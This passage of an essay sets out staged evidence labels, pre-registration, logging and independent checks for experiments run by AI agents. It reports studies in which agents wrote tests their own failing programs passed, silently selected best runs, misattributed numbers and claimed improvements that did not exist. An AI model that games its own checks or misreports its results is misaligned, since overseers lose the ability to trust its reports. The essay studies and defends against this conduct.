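Grosso and colleagues recommend two stages for machine-learning searches for anything unusual. The first stage only flags anomalies. In the second, physicists look for a specific signal in independent data and claim a discovery only if the signal reaches 5σ after correction.

### Candidate genes and genome-wide studies

Geneticists used to study conditions such as depression one gene at a time. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene that seems biologically relevant and test whether one version of it is more common among patients. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression, with few robust findings, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. One analysis pooled 39 studies of a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin. The studies had 6,836 patients in total, an average of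 about 175 each, and the pooled result was a 9% difference in the odds of depression. A study would need a sample of about 9,600 to detect an effect that small with 80% power.

In a 2019 study with high statistical power, Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, some of which had been popular research subjects for decades. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports that they found little evidence linking the usual variants of any of these genes to depression.

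In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of variants instead of choosing a gene in advance. They call a variant "genome-wide significant" if its p-value is below 5 in 100 million, which is the usual 5% threshold divided by a million. A million variants unrelated to the trait would produce about 50,000 false positives at the 5% threshold, but only 0.05 on average at the stricter one. Researchers then test the variants that pass in a new sample of people. This second test can be much less strict because it covers fewer variants. If 10 are left, a threshold of 0.5% for each keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

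To keep 80% power at a threshold a million times stricter, a study needs only about five times as many people. The true effect must be about 6.3 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample must grow by a factor of (6.3/2.8)².

Older genetic studies of depression often reported large effects, particularly for combinations of a gene and an experience, but they had modest samples and could be analyzed in many ways. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reports that large genome-wide studies have since linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, each with a very small effect. Any single common variant is therefore unlikely to have a large effect.

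Researchers in the candidate-gene studies chose each gene for a biological reason before testing it, but those reasons were poor guides to which genes mattered. Each hypothesis was therefore unlikely to be true before it was tested, and the samples were too small to make up for that. An agent's explanation of why a new learning schedule should work deserves similar caution.

### Readiness levels

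NASA rates new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, from "basic principles" to "successful mission operations". In 2020, Przybylski, Lewis and colleagues proposed similar "evidence readiness levels" for behavioural science. Psychologists were offering governments advice on the COVID-19 pandemic, and the group doubted that the psychologists' findings were ready for use. University of Oxford's *NASA-style caution needed before allowing research to influence policy* (2020) describes the aim as ensuring that governments adopt new ideas only after adequate testing. Université Grenoble Alpes reported that, if such testing was impossible, the group wanted researchers to attach a "warning label" stating the limits of the evidence.

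Other behavioural scientists objected to the comparison with spacecraft. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, whose author led a team advising governments, calls the proposal "undermining and unhelpful" and expresses the fear that policymakers would use it as a reason to ignore behavioural research. *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* argues that NASA can postpone a launch, but governments in a pandemic must adopt some measures immediately, and that imperfect evidence is a better basis for these than intuition.

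The second objection is a good argument about when to act, but not against labelling the evidence. A government may have to act on an exploratory result, and if the result is labelled as exploratory, officials know to watch for failure and collect better data in the meantime. Similarly, a developer might reasonably use the new learning schedule after one promising test, if it takes few resources to try and is easy to undo, without calling it an established improvement.

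A single ladder also assumes that results progress in one direction. NASA's levels suit a device that engineers develop for a particular mission. A finding about behaviour may hold in one country and fail in another, so its level depends on where someone wants to use it. Researchers have not settled on one scale for policy either. Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues, who included NASA's chief scientist, proposed a different one, THEARI, in *Standards for evidence in policy decision-making*. Governments can ignore both scales, and neither has a record like that of drug trials to judge it by.

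### What carries over to other fields

Drug trials, particle physics and genome-wide studies have four features in common that would also be useful in other fields:

| | Drug trials | Particle physics | Genome-wide studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark fixed in advance | Criteria for the main outcomes of each trial | 5σ | 5 in 100 million |
| New data | New patients in each phase | Further data, often from a second experiment | A replication sample |
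| Restricted term | "Approved", for a named use | "Discovery" | "Genome-wide significant" |
| Who can refuse it | A regulator | The experiment's own reviewers, and journals | Journals and their reviewers |

These features work best together. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could not count a p-value of 0.027 as a success because they had already set a stricter criterion. But that criterion would have been little help if they had applied it to the phase 2 patients, whose unusual results prompted the second trial. A small study favoured the CoStar stent, and only the FDA's refusal led to the larger one. In an automated system, the agent that proposes a change should not be able to approve it.

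Experiments run by AI should not copy the thresholds themselves from other fields. Physicists and geneticists use very strict thresholds because they search so many places and expect to find so little. The right threshold also depends on the harm an error could do. Physicists need only 95% confidence to rule out a particle at a given mass, because later experiments can correct a false exclusion, but a false discovery could redirect the work of a whole field. A drug trial could not usually recruit enough patients to meet a 5σ threshold for a modest benefit, and the patients in the comparison group would go without a useful drug while researchers tried. Training runs for a small language model are cheap enough to allow a strict threshold, but those for a large one may not be.

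Fields also differ in how much testing a claim needs beyond its original setting. A particle has the same properties in every laboratory, so physicists who confirm its existence need not repeat the search in other countries. A drug's effect can depend on the patient, the dose and the disease, as Qutenza's did. Changes to a training recipe are more like drugs, because the same change may help a small model and harm a large one.

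## Setting stages, labels and conditions for AI-run experiments

No field has agreed on a standard for labelling the results of AI-run experiments. The scheme below combines the pass thresholds and second samples used in physics, genetics and drug trials with the logs and approval rules that developers have begun to build for research agents. A result must meet every condition in a row to carry that row's label, and it can lose the label later.

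| Label | Entry condition | Evidence required | Permitted claim | Who may promote the result | What demotes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | The reported numbers come out again from the saved files. | A log of every attempt, with code, seeds and raw scores | "This schedule scored best of 40 changes on one small model and may deserve a larger test." | The agent, once a program has checked the log | Missing runs, or numbers that nobody can reproduce. The result then loses every label. |
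| Confirmed in the tested setting | The change passes a mark fixed in advance, on fresh data. | A dated plan, and an outcome for every planned run | "It beats the old schedule by about this much, on this model and kind of task." | A program that applies the fixed rule, or a person, but never the agent that proposed the change | A departure from the plan or a leak of test data, which sends it back to exploratory |
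| Independently replicated | Another team passes a test that it fixed in advance, on new data. | That team's plan and results, and any replications that failed | "Two teams found the gain separately." | Someone outside both teams | A larger replication that fails, or a fault that both teams shared. It drops to whichever label the remaining evidence supports. |
| Established for a stated range | The gain holds in tests spread across the range. | Results for each model size, dataset and task tested, including failures | "It helps models of these sizes on these tasks." | Reviewers with no stake in the result | A failure inside the range. Reviewers narrow the range or withdraw the label. |

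Each claim gets its own label, so claims from the same experiment can have different labels. For example, "the new schedule raises the score" might be confirmed while "it works because the model takes smaller steps early in training" is still exploratory. Running a hypothesis test does not by itself make a comparison confirmatory, as Lange and colleagues point out.

A claim that fails a later test may still hold in a weaker form. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* suggests weakening a claim or narrowing its boundary when the evidence falls short. If the schedule helps small models and harms large ones, reviewers can limit the claim to small models. But they would be choosing that limit after seeing the data, so the narrower claim should keep its label only if the tests on small models would have justified the label by themselves.

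### How strict to make the first screen

Every scheme needs a rule for which pilot results go on to a confirmatory test. In the search over 200 changes, 20 add 0.8 points each and 180 do nothing. The agent tries each change on two seeds and uses a strict screen, which a useless change passes 5% of the time. About 13 changes pass. The agent could instead lower the pass mark from 1.64 points to 0.84, which a useless change would reach 20% of the time.

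Each change that passes then gets a confirmatory test on fresh data, with a 5% error rate and 90% power. To pass this test, a change must show a measured gain of at least 1.64 standard errors. A real improvement has a 90% chance of passing if its true gain is 1.28 standard errors above that mark. So 0.8 points must equal about 2.93 standard errors, and the standard error must be about 0.27 points. With n runs of each recipe, the standard error is √(2/n), so n must be 27 and each test takes 54 runs.

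| Step | Strict screen (5%) | Lenient screen (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the pilot for a gain of 0.8 points | 20% | 48% |
| Real improvements that pass the pilot, out of 20 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Useless changes that pass the pilot, out of 180 | 9 | 36 |
| Changes sent to a confirmatory test | 13 | 46 |
| Real improvements accepted (90% of those tested) | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Useless changes accepted (5% of those tested) | 0.45 | 1.8 |
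| Share of accepted changes that are real | 89% | 83% |
| Confirmatory runs, at 54 per change | about 700 | about 2,480 |

The lenient screen finds more than twice as many real improvements as the strict one, but needs about three and a half times as many confirmatory runs. Each design also needs 800 pilot runs. With those included, the strict design uses about 1,500 runs, or 420 per real improvement, and the lenient design uses 3,280, or 380 per real improvement. The extra 1,780 runs yield about five more improvements, at roughly 350 runs each, so the choice depends on whether a gain of 0.8 points is worth that much computing.

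Skipping the screen would be wasteful. Confirmatory tests of all 200 changes would take 10,800 runs. They would find 18 of the 20 real improvements but also accept 9 useless changes, so only 67% of the accepted changes would be real improvements.

A team can raise the share of accepted changes that work from 83% back to 89% by cutting the second test's error rate from 5% to 3%, which takes 64 runs per change instead of 54. The team may need to cut the error rate much further if good ideas are rare. If only 2 of the 200 changes worked, 42% of the accepted changes would be real after the strict screen and 31% after the lenient one.

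Drug researchers have done similar calculations. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, simulated 100 treatments entering phase 2, of which 25 worked:

| Phase 2 design | Effective treatments that pass both phases | Profit, compared with the usual design |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, 50% power (the usual design) | 40% | |
| 1% threshold, 50% power | 40% | 13% lower |
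| 5% threshold, 80% power | 65% | 52% higher |
| 20% threshold, 95% power | 77% | 77% higher |

Most of the benefit came from higher power, which requires more patients, and a lenient threshold helped further. Burt and colleagues found the last design by searching many combinations, and they call it exploratory. The advantage shrinks when fewer treatments work. If only 10% do, as in the agent's search, higher-power trials are worthwhile only when each patient costs relatively little.

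The best threshold can be even more lenient. In *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out that not testing whether a treatment works in a pilot, as many guidelines recommend, amounts to using a test that every treatment passes. They redesigned a diabetes pilot and its main trial together, weighing the benefit to patients against the cost of recruiting them. In the best design, a useless treatment passed the pilot 39% of the time and the main trial 4.1% of the time, so it passed both 1.6% of the time. The gain over the best design with no test in the pilot was worth about 66 participants. The calculation assumes that both trials measure the same outcome, which is often untrue when the pilot uses a quick substitute. Earlier proposals in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* put the threshold at 20% or 25%.

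An agent that improves itself faces the same choice every time it revises its own instructions. *ScienceClaw* (2026) works through a case where each revision affects two test episodes. If the agent accepts any revision that helps more episodes than it harms, it accepts a useless revision 17% of the time and a good one 65% of the time. If it requires both episodes to improve, these figures fall to 1% and 25%.

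A stricter rule doesn't always do this much harm. In ten runs of a prompt-editing loop, *TAME* (2026) found that 45% of the edits accepted without a safety margin didn't improve the test result. A margin of one standard error cut the number of accepted edits to a third, and the final prompts were about as good. Rejecting some real improvements may have done little harm because a loop gets many chances to find others.

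### What gates cost in lost discoveries

Gates can slow research down and discard true effects. The strict design loses more than 16 of the 20 real improvements, 16 of them in the pilot, because two seeds are too few to detect them. With the lenient screen, the confirmatory gate discards about one real improvement and 34 useless changes. An agent that skipped this gate and announced all 46 changes as improvements would be wrong about 36 of them.

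The agent can also keep working on changes that fail the pilot, because a gate restricts only what it may assert. For example, a change with a measured gain of 1 point fails the strict screen and, by the same calculation as before, has about a 15% chance of being real. That is far too low to tell other people that the change works, but it might justify doing 54 runs to find out. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), which compares automated research to testing software with random inputs, makes a similar distinction between using scores to organise a search and using them to validate what the search finds.

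Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, make a stronger objection. They simulated a community that runs 100 experiments, 9 of which could find a true effect. In one version, researchers repeat every significant result before publishing it. In the other, they publish immediately, and the community repeats only the results that interest it, about one in ten. Both versions found the same number of true effects that interested the community. Repeating results before publication took about 10% more experiments when researchers searched at random, and nearly 40% more when a perfect theory guided them. In theory-guided research where null results also counted, it took at least 50% more.

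Confirming a result that nobody will use may be wasteful. A team could publish all 46 of the agent's candidates as exploratory and confirm only those that someone wants to adopt. But this works only if readers take the label seriously. In the simulated community, about 12 of the 100 experiments give a significant result, and nearly 5 of these are false. Lewandowsky and Oberauer worry that the media, and even other researchers, would trust such results too much. They propose publishing the results provisionally, with an embargo on citations and media coverage for perhaps a year, and withdrawing any that fail to replicate.

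Other agents may also read an agent's results, as may the same agent an hour later. In the speedrun that Shi and colleagues analysed, most follow-up experiments built on improvements that weren't real, so the label needs to be in the files that agents read as well as in the final report.

### What to fix before the pilot starts

A search has to be flexible, but the researcher must still set aside the questions for the confirmatory test before the agent can see them, and start the log before the first attempt. The researcher can choose the number of confirmatory runs after the pilot, which shows how noisy the scores are, but must fix it before any of those runs begin.

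ml-lab's *Evaluation Methodology* describes a small working version for machine-learning investigations. The hypothesis, the measures and the pass criteria go into a file before any experiment code runs. A monitor then watches for changes that conflict with the file, and a serious conflict stops the experiment. Researchers may amend the plan, but they have to record what prompted the amendment and why. ml-lab introduced these rules after changes to the code in an earlier version had silently broken the experiment's design.

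Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a fuller plan called a study contract. It lists the question, the data, the conditions to compare, the measures, every expected run, and the evidence each claim would need. It also specifies which decisions the agent may change during the study, such as when to stop a search early. If the agent goes beyond these, it needs new approval or must label the work as exploratory.

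Their main argument for a contract is that reviewers cannot detect some faults without one. For example, two studies might have identical files with no results on a second dataset, though only one study's plan required those results. A reviewer who sees only the files has to give both studies the same verdict, however careful the review.

Waks and Glocker tested this on eight study packages, each with a planted fault. At least 16 of 18 AI judges noticed each fault that left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal computing budgets. Only one judge noticed that a required results file was missing, and two noticed that nobody had declared how the data were split. A program that had the approved plan caught all eight faults, but it also had a rule written for each one, so the test can't show how much the plan contributed.

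The plan should specify when to check the results. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated a test of robot-control programs in which the experimenter checks the scores every 100 trials and stops as soon as one program looks better. With up to 1,200 trials, a nominal 5% test had a 16% chance of promoting a program that was no better.

The pass mark also needs to reflect how much the difference between recipes varies by chance. In *AutoScientists*, the agents accept a gain without a second run if it exceeds two standard deviations of a single run's score. But the difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If each recipe has run once, a change with no effect will therefore pass about 8% of the time, which is reasonable for a screen but too lenient for a confirmatory test.

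Finally, the plan should specify when the reserved questions no longer count as new data. A test's stated error rate applies to one fixed candidate on new data, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* notes, and reusing the data in later rounds invalidates it. All 46 candidates can share one set of reserved questions if the agent fixes the list of candidates first and sees no scores until every test has finished. After that, the agent can still use the questions to search for new candidates. The agent in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) uses each batch of data this way, first as evidence in an analysis fixed in advance and then as feedback for finding new candidates.

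### Logging attempts and failures

The log should include every attempt, because how to interpret the best score depends on how many attempts were made. If five agents each try 40 changes and one reports a winner, the log should show 200 attempts. It should also list planned runs that never finished. In Waks and Glocker's example, 20 of 24 planned runs succeed. The record must account for all 24, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same run, not an extra run.

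Failures need different treatment depending on their cause. AI Engineer separates four outcomes, which for the learning schedule would look like this:

| Outcome | Example | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | A precise test rules out any gain large enough to matter. | The claim fails for this model and task, and the result stays on record. |
| Inconclusive | The gain could be zero or could be 2 points. | The claim stays exploratory until a larger test. |
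| Invalid measurement | Some test questions were in the training data. | The score counts for nothing, and the test must start again with new questions. |
| Execution failure | A run crashed before producing a score. | The run stays in the count, and the plan says whether the agent may retry it. |

A crash can be a result. For example, if the new schedule makes training collapse in 4 of 27 runs, averaging only the other 23 makes the schedule look better than it is. The plan should therefore specify how to score collapsed runs.

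A change that fails its confirmatory test can get another test, with a new plan and fresh data, but its record should still show the earlier failure. A useless change that gets three separate tests at the 5% level has a 14% chance of passing at least one.

*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) keeps such records in a claim ledger, which lists each claim as planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden. An agent can add evidence, but it cannot erase any or mark its own claim as admitted. The ledger is stored outside the agent's conversation because an agent that keeps its own list could rewrite it, or lose the blocked claims when it condenses its notes. *AutoResearch* (2026) counts a negative result as a valid research outcome if it is well supported, and does not count a positive result that lacks support.

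The reason for stopping also limits the conclusion. An agent that runs out of budget after 40 changes can report that it found nothing better than the old schedule among those 40, but not that the old schedule is the best one.

### Whether the agent may judge its own results

An agent can reasonably decide what to try next, but it should not decide whether its own result has passed a gate, even if it writes tests for the purpose. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari games and tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's final Pong program averaged −21, the lowest possible score, but got a perfect score on the tests GPT-5.5 had written.

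Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and returned only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. With this check, GPT-5.5's average score in the game Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2. The average was only 8.3 when the agent could also see the scores from the check. The hidden check helped all six models tested on Breakout, but hiding the scores made little difference for some of them, and each average comes from only three seeds.

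This check is weaker than a confirmatory test because it accepts any program that isn't clearly worse. It can protect a working system from damage, but it would also let through a harmless change that was useless.

Giving the decision to a better AI reviewer may not be enough. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent an open-ended task whose success depended on simulated users it could not observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of them brought none. When a strong AI judge reviewed the agent's files and changes, 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the files showed whether the work had succeeded, the judge accepted no false improvements. This was a small pilot with one agent, but it suggests that a judge's access to the outcome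 can matter more than its ability.

A simple program is often the best way to decide the confirmatory gate. It reads the scores directly from the runs and compares the average with the pass mark. Wider claims need human judgement about whether two teams were independent, or whether the tests cover the stated range. Waks and Glocker require a person to authenticate every approval and promotion outside the agent's own channels, so an agent cannot promote a result by reporting that someone agreed to it in a chat.

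### Acting on a result that nobody has confirmed

Some results justify action before anyone can confirm them. Suppose testers send 200 dangerous requests to a model trained with the new schedule and 200 to one trained with the old schedule. The first model complies with 3 requests and the second with none. If the schedule made no difference, all 3 would come from the new model about 12% of the time, so the result would not meet a 5% significance threshold. It is still a good reason to hold the new model back while someone investigates.

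Whether to delay a model's release because of a pilot result depends on what each mistake would cost. If the delay costs $10,000 and releasing a dangerous model would cause $1 million of harm, the delay is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that harm. A pilot can easily provide enough evidence to justify the delay while falling far short of confirming that the model is dangerous.

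The label should stay "exploratory". The record should list the precaution separately, with its reason, the test that would settle the question and a review date. Otherwise a later reader may take the delay as evidence that the schedule is dangerous.

The same reasoning can require more evidence before acting. If a pilot suggests that a safety filter does nothing, removing the filter could be dangerous. A pilot in which a model refuses all 200 dangerous requests also offers little reassurance, because a model that complied with 1.5% of such requests would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

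### Existence claims and proofs

Part of the warning about the new model can be confirmed without a larger sample. If someone reads the three answers and finds that they are dangerous, that proves the model can comply with such requests. How often it complies, and whether the schedule is the cause, are still exploratory questions.

One sound example is enough to show that something is possible, however many attempts came before it. The gate for such a claim should test whether the example is what it appears to be. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making 40 target materials. According to AI Engineer, a later reanalysis supported 36 of them and left 4 inconclusive, because the X-ray measurements alone could not establish what the laboratory had made. Making more materials would not have resolved those 4. According to the correction, "novel" meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not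 necessarily new to science.

An existence claim needs more data if its example depends on a noisy measurement. For instance, the top scorer among 200 changes doesn't by itself prove that at least one of them raises the score, because it may have come out on top by chance. It needs a confirmatory test like any other change.

Mathematical proofs need no sample. Ding and colleagues describe proof assistants, programs that check each step of a formal proof, as sound and deterministic verifiers. A proof that passes covers every case in the theorem, whether the agent found it on the first attempt or the thousandth. The remaining check is whether the formal statement, including any assumptions it relies on, means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

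A proof can also support a narrower claim than readers expect. An agent might prove that the new learning schedule reaches the best solution faster on problems with a single smooth valley. Training a language model is not such a problem, so even with this proof, the claim that the schedule improves language models would remain exploratory.

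## Checking that the recorded runs support the pilot result

A result needs a sound record before it can receive even the weakest label, so the first gate comes before anyone repeats the experiment. At this gate, a program, or a person other than the agent's developer, confirms that the agent ran the experiment as described and that the experiment produced the reported number. This usually takes far less computing than new training runs, and it can keep a team from using 54 runs to test a gain that never existed.

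For the new learning schedule, there are five steps:

1. List every run against the plan. The agent tried 40 changes and trained the model once with each change and once without, so there should be 80 runs. Each needs an outcome, even if it crashed.
2. Trace each reported number to a log entry. The 3-point gain is the difference between two scores, so both must come from the right runs and the right benchmark.
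3. Compare the described method with the code. If the report describes two recipes that differ only in the schedule, their configuration files should differ only there.
4. Recompute the main result from the model's saved answers, not from the agent's summary of them.
5. Look for attempts that the report leaves out. If a run takes five minutes, 80 runs take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the computing bill is for ten hours, there may be about 40 more runs to find.

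Doing the steps in this order saves work. If a run is missing, the check can stop before anyone reads the code, and the log entries found in the second step show which version of the code to read in the third.

The last step can change the conclusion even if the first four reveal no problems. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match a recent training technique. Agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The task did not allow this selection, and the agents mentioned it only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

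### Real numbers in the wrong place

The second step is harder than it looks, because two scores can both be real and in the logs and still be the wrong ones to compare. Suppose the model scored 61.4 with the new schedule and 58.4 with the old one, a gain of 3.0 points. If the agent had copied the old schedule's score from halfway through training, say 57.1, it would have reported a gain of 4.3 points.

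Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this misattribution. To find out how common it is, they took 256 numbers from 18 papers submitted to *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which most of the agents' submissions failed an integrity check. An annotator saw each number in context, along with the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and judged whether the right result supported it. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and gave the same label 94% of the time.

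Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results:

| Where the number came from | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The result that the paper describes | 158 |
| A different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Nowhere in the available files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so it can't show directly how often agents get their numbers right. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

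Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the new method with the baseline's score. One presented a single seed's result as the average over three. Another reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the closest match in the files was a recorded step time of 1.57 seconds. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing without saving them.

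Searching the agent's files for each reported value and flagging any that are missing is a poor way to find invented numbers. On this sample, it would have missed 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers altered the final digits of reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

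Their own program also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a result file listed "half_chain_entropy_bits" as 0.87487. The program then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and the original value matches better than all the altered ones.

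The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had judged 78 of these traceable. But 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so a person should check the uncertified numbers before anyone calls them errors. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators saw. The model accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

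Alfaqeeh and colleagues think agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting numbers into their reports directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

They also looked at the verdicts of the benchmark's AI judge, which most often faulted papers at the third step, where it compared the method with the code. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

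The verdicts depend on the judge. On a sample of 30 submissions, the official judge passed 6 and a second AI judge passed 12. The official judge also checked only two or three numerical claims per paper. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well on those claims, but the tracing program certified 14% of all their numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra's. A team that checks only the headline result may miss errors in the rest of the report.

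The study covers one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also stress that a certified number can come from a badly designed experiment.

### Tools that make the record checkable

A number that can be traced to its source may still not support the sentence it appears in. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a software library that turns a claim into a test a program can run. Someone, usually the agent that did the research, first writes down which cases count, which quantities to compare, what relation must hold between them and how to treat small differences.

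For the learning schedule, a claim might be that the average score over 16 runs is higher with the new schedule than with the old one on each of three named benchmarks. The cases are the three benchmarks, the quantities are the two averages, and the relation is "higher". Once this is written down, one unlucky seed or a result on a fourth benchmark can't refute the claim.

He and colleagues give a real example of the second problem. One paper claimed that a new measure predicts a model's accuracy better than the usual one on four datasets. The reported figures support the claim on those four but contradict it on a fifth, which the claim excludes. A test that included every dataset in the table would wrongly reject the claim.

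ARATest returns one of three verdicts: the claim holds, the evidence violates it, or the test is inconclusive. For a violation, the library also returns the failing cases so that anyone can check them. The researchers tried it on 243 claims from 33 structured research records. They could write faithful tests and connect them to evidence for only 54 claims. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive.

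Two of the violations came from errors in published papers, where a sentence gave numbers that contradicted the paper's own table. The papers' authors confirmed both mistakes. Four others came from errors in the structured record, not in the paper. He and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a warning to investigate.

They also planted 553 errors in tables of results. ARATest found all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 correct tables, while two AI judges found 342 and 319. AI judges may do much better on other tasks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI models could detect in papers that evaluate government policies. In July 2026 one model found 99%, up from about 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. The 99% figure doesn't measure false alarms, which matter if each one takes a researcher an afternoon to resolve.

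According to He and colleagues, passing a test supports a claim only for the cases checked. They designed ARATest's forms of test using the same 243 claims, so ARATest may cover fewer claims in new papers. Their results do not measure whether the claims are scientifically valid.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a registry that records how an agent reached its conclusions. The agent enters each hypothesis with the probability that it is true, and can change this probability only by attaching evidence and certifying that the evidence is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. Every entry stays in the registry, even if the agent abandons the idea.

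An agent might record the hypothesis "the new schedule improves training" with a probability of 0.35, add the 3-point gain as evidence, and raise the probability to 0.6. A reader could then see that the increase was based on one training run and that the probability was still below the threshold.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model favours. On one of the questions, they also compared it with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times. In the planning agent's runs, 83% of the counted steps were tests, and none explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol regularly updated its beliefs explicitly, but it had tools and instructions for this, so the comparison does not show that its conclusions were more accurate.

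The agent chooses the probabilities and judges its own evidence, which Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest having a program or an independent auditor judge the evidence instead. They also found that the agent never overturned a hypothesis to which it had given an initial probability above 0.7. It may have chosen those hypotheses well or not tested them hard enough.

The three tools check different parts of the record:

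| Tool | What a pass means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number-tracing program | The number comes from the result that the paper describes. | A flaw in the experiment |
| ARATest | The claimed relation holds in the cases checked. | Any other case, and claims that do not fit one of its tests |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | The agent attached evidence before it changed its mind. | Evidence that the agent misjudged |

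### Reruns of papers from ICML 2026

Researchers have begun to check human-written papers in a similar way, mostly using AI agents. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, audited all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with those in the papers.

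Two Chinese articles, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) and 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), report that the audit's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8. 机器之心 counts these papers out of 105 completed reruns, while 程 counts them out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. With either total, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten.

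Much of the shortfall came from experiments that the agents did not complete. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. This rose to between 42% and 50% after SAI left out experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Failures in a rerun can have several causes, which lead to different conclusions:

| What went wrong | Example | What follows for the claim |
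|---|---|---|
| Missing files | A paper reports scores from an AI judge, but its code contains neither the judge nor a script that produces the scores. | Nobody can check it until the files turn up. |
| Unavailable models | Four papers depend on models that are no longer online. | Nobody can reproduce the original result exactly. |
| Mismatched description | A paper advertises training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. | It is wrong for the released version. |
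| Different result | The code runs but gives another number. | Someone must find out whether the cause is an error, chance or a difference in the setup. |

程 points out that failing to reproduce a result is very different from fraud. A gate should still block a result when files are missing, because the agent that produced it can usually supply them or rerun the experiment.

SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper. The estimate was more than $100,000 each for 17 papers, and almost $2.2 million for one of them. It therefore makes sense to recompute results from saved outputs first, and to pay for a full rerun only if something does not match or the outputs are missing.

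In a larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited volunteers to use coding agents to test papers claim by claim and publish a logbook of each attempt. An automated judge then checked the logbooks. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or contested.

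Separate teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. A single failed attempt may reflect a mistake by the person or agent who made it, so the logbook needs the same checks as the original record.

Agents can also compare a paper with its code without repeating the main experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They could obtain code for 87. Their system found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code or differences between the code and the described method. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these discrepancies and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial.

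Discrepancies are also common where authors have published the material needed to check their work. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to repeat the calculations from 4,452 replication packages for economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). This count does not measure how many of the articles' conclusions would change.

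### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

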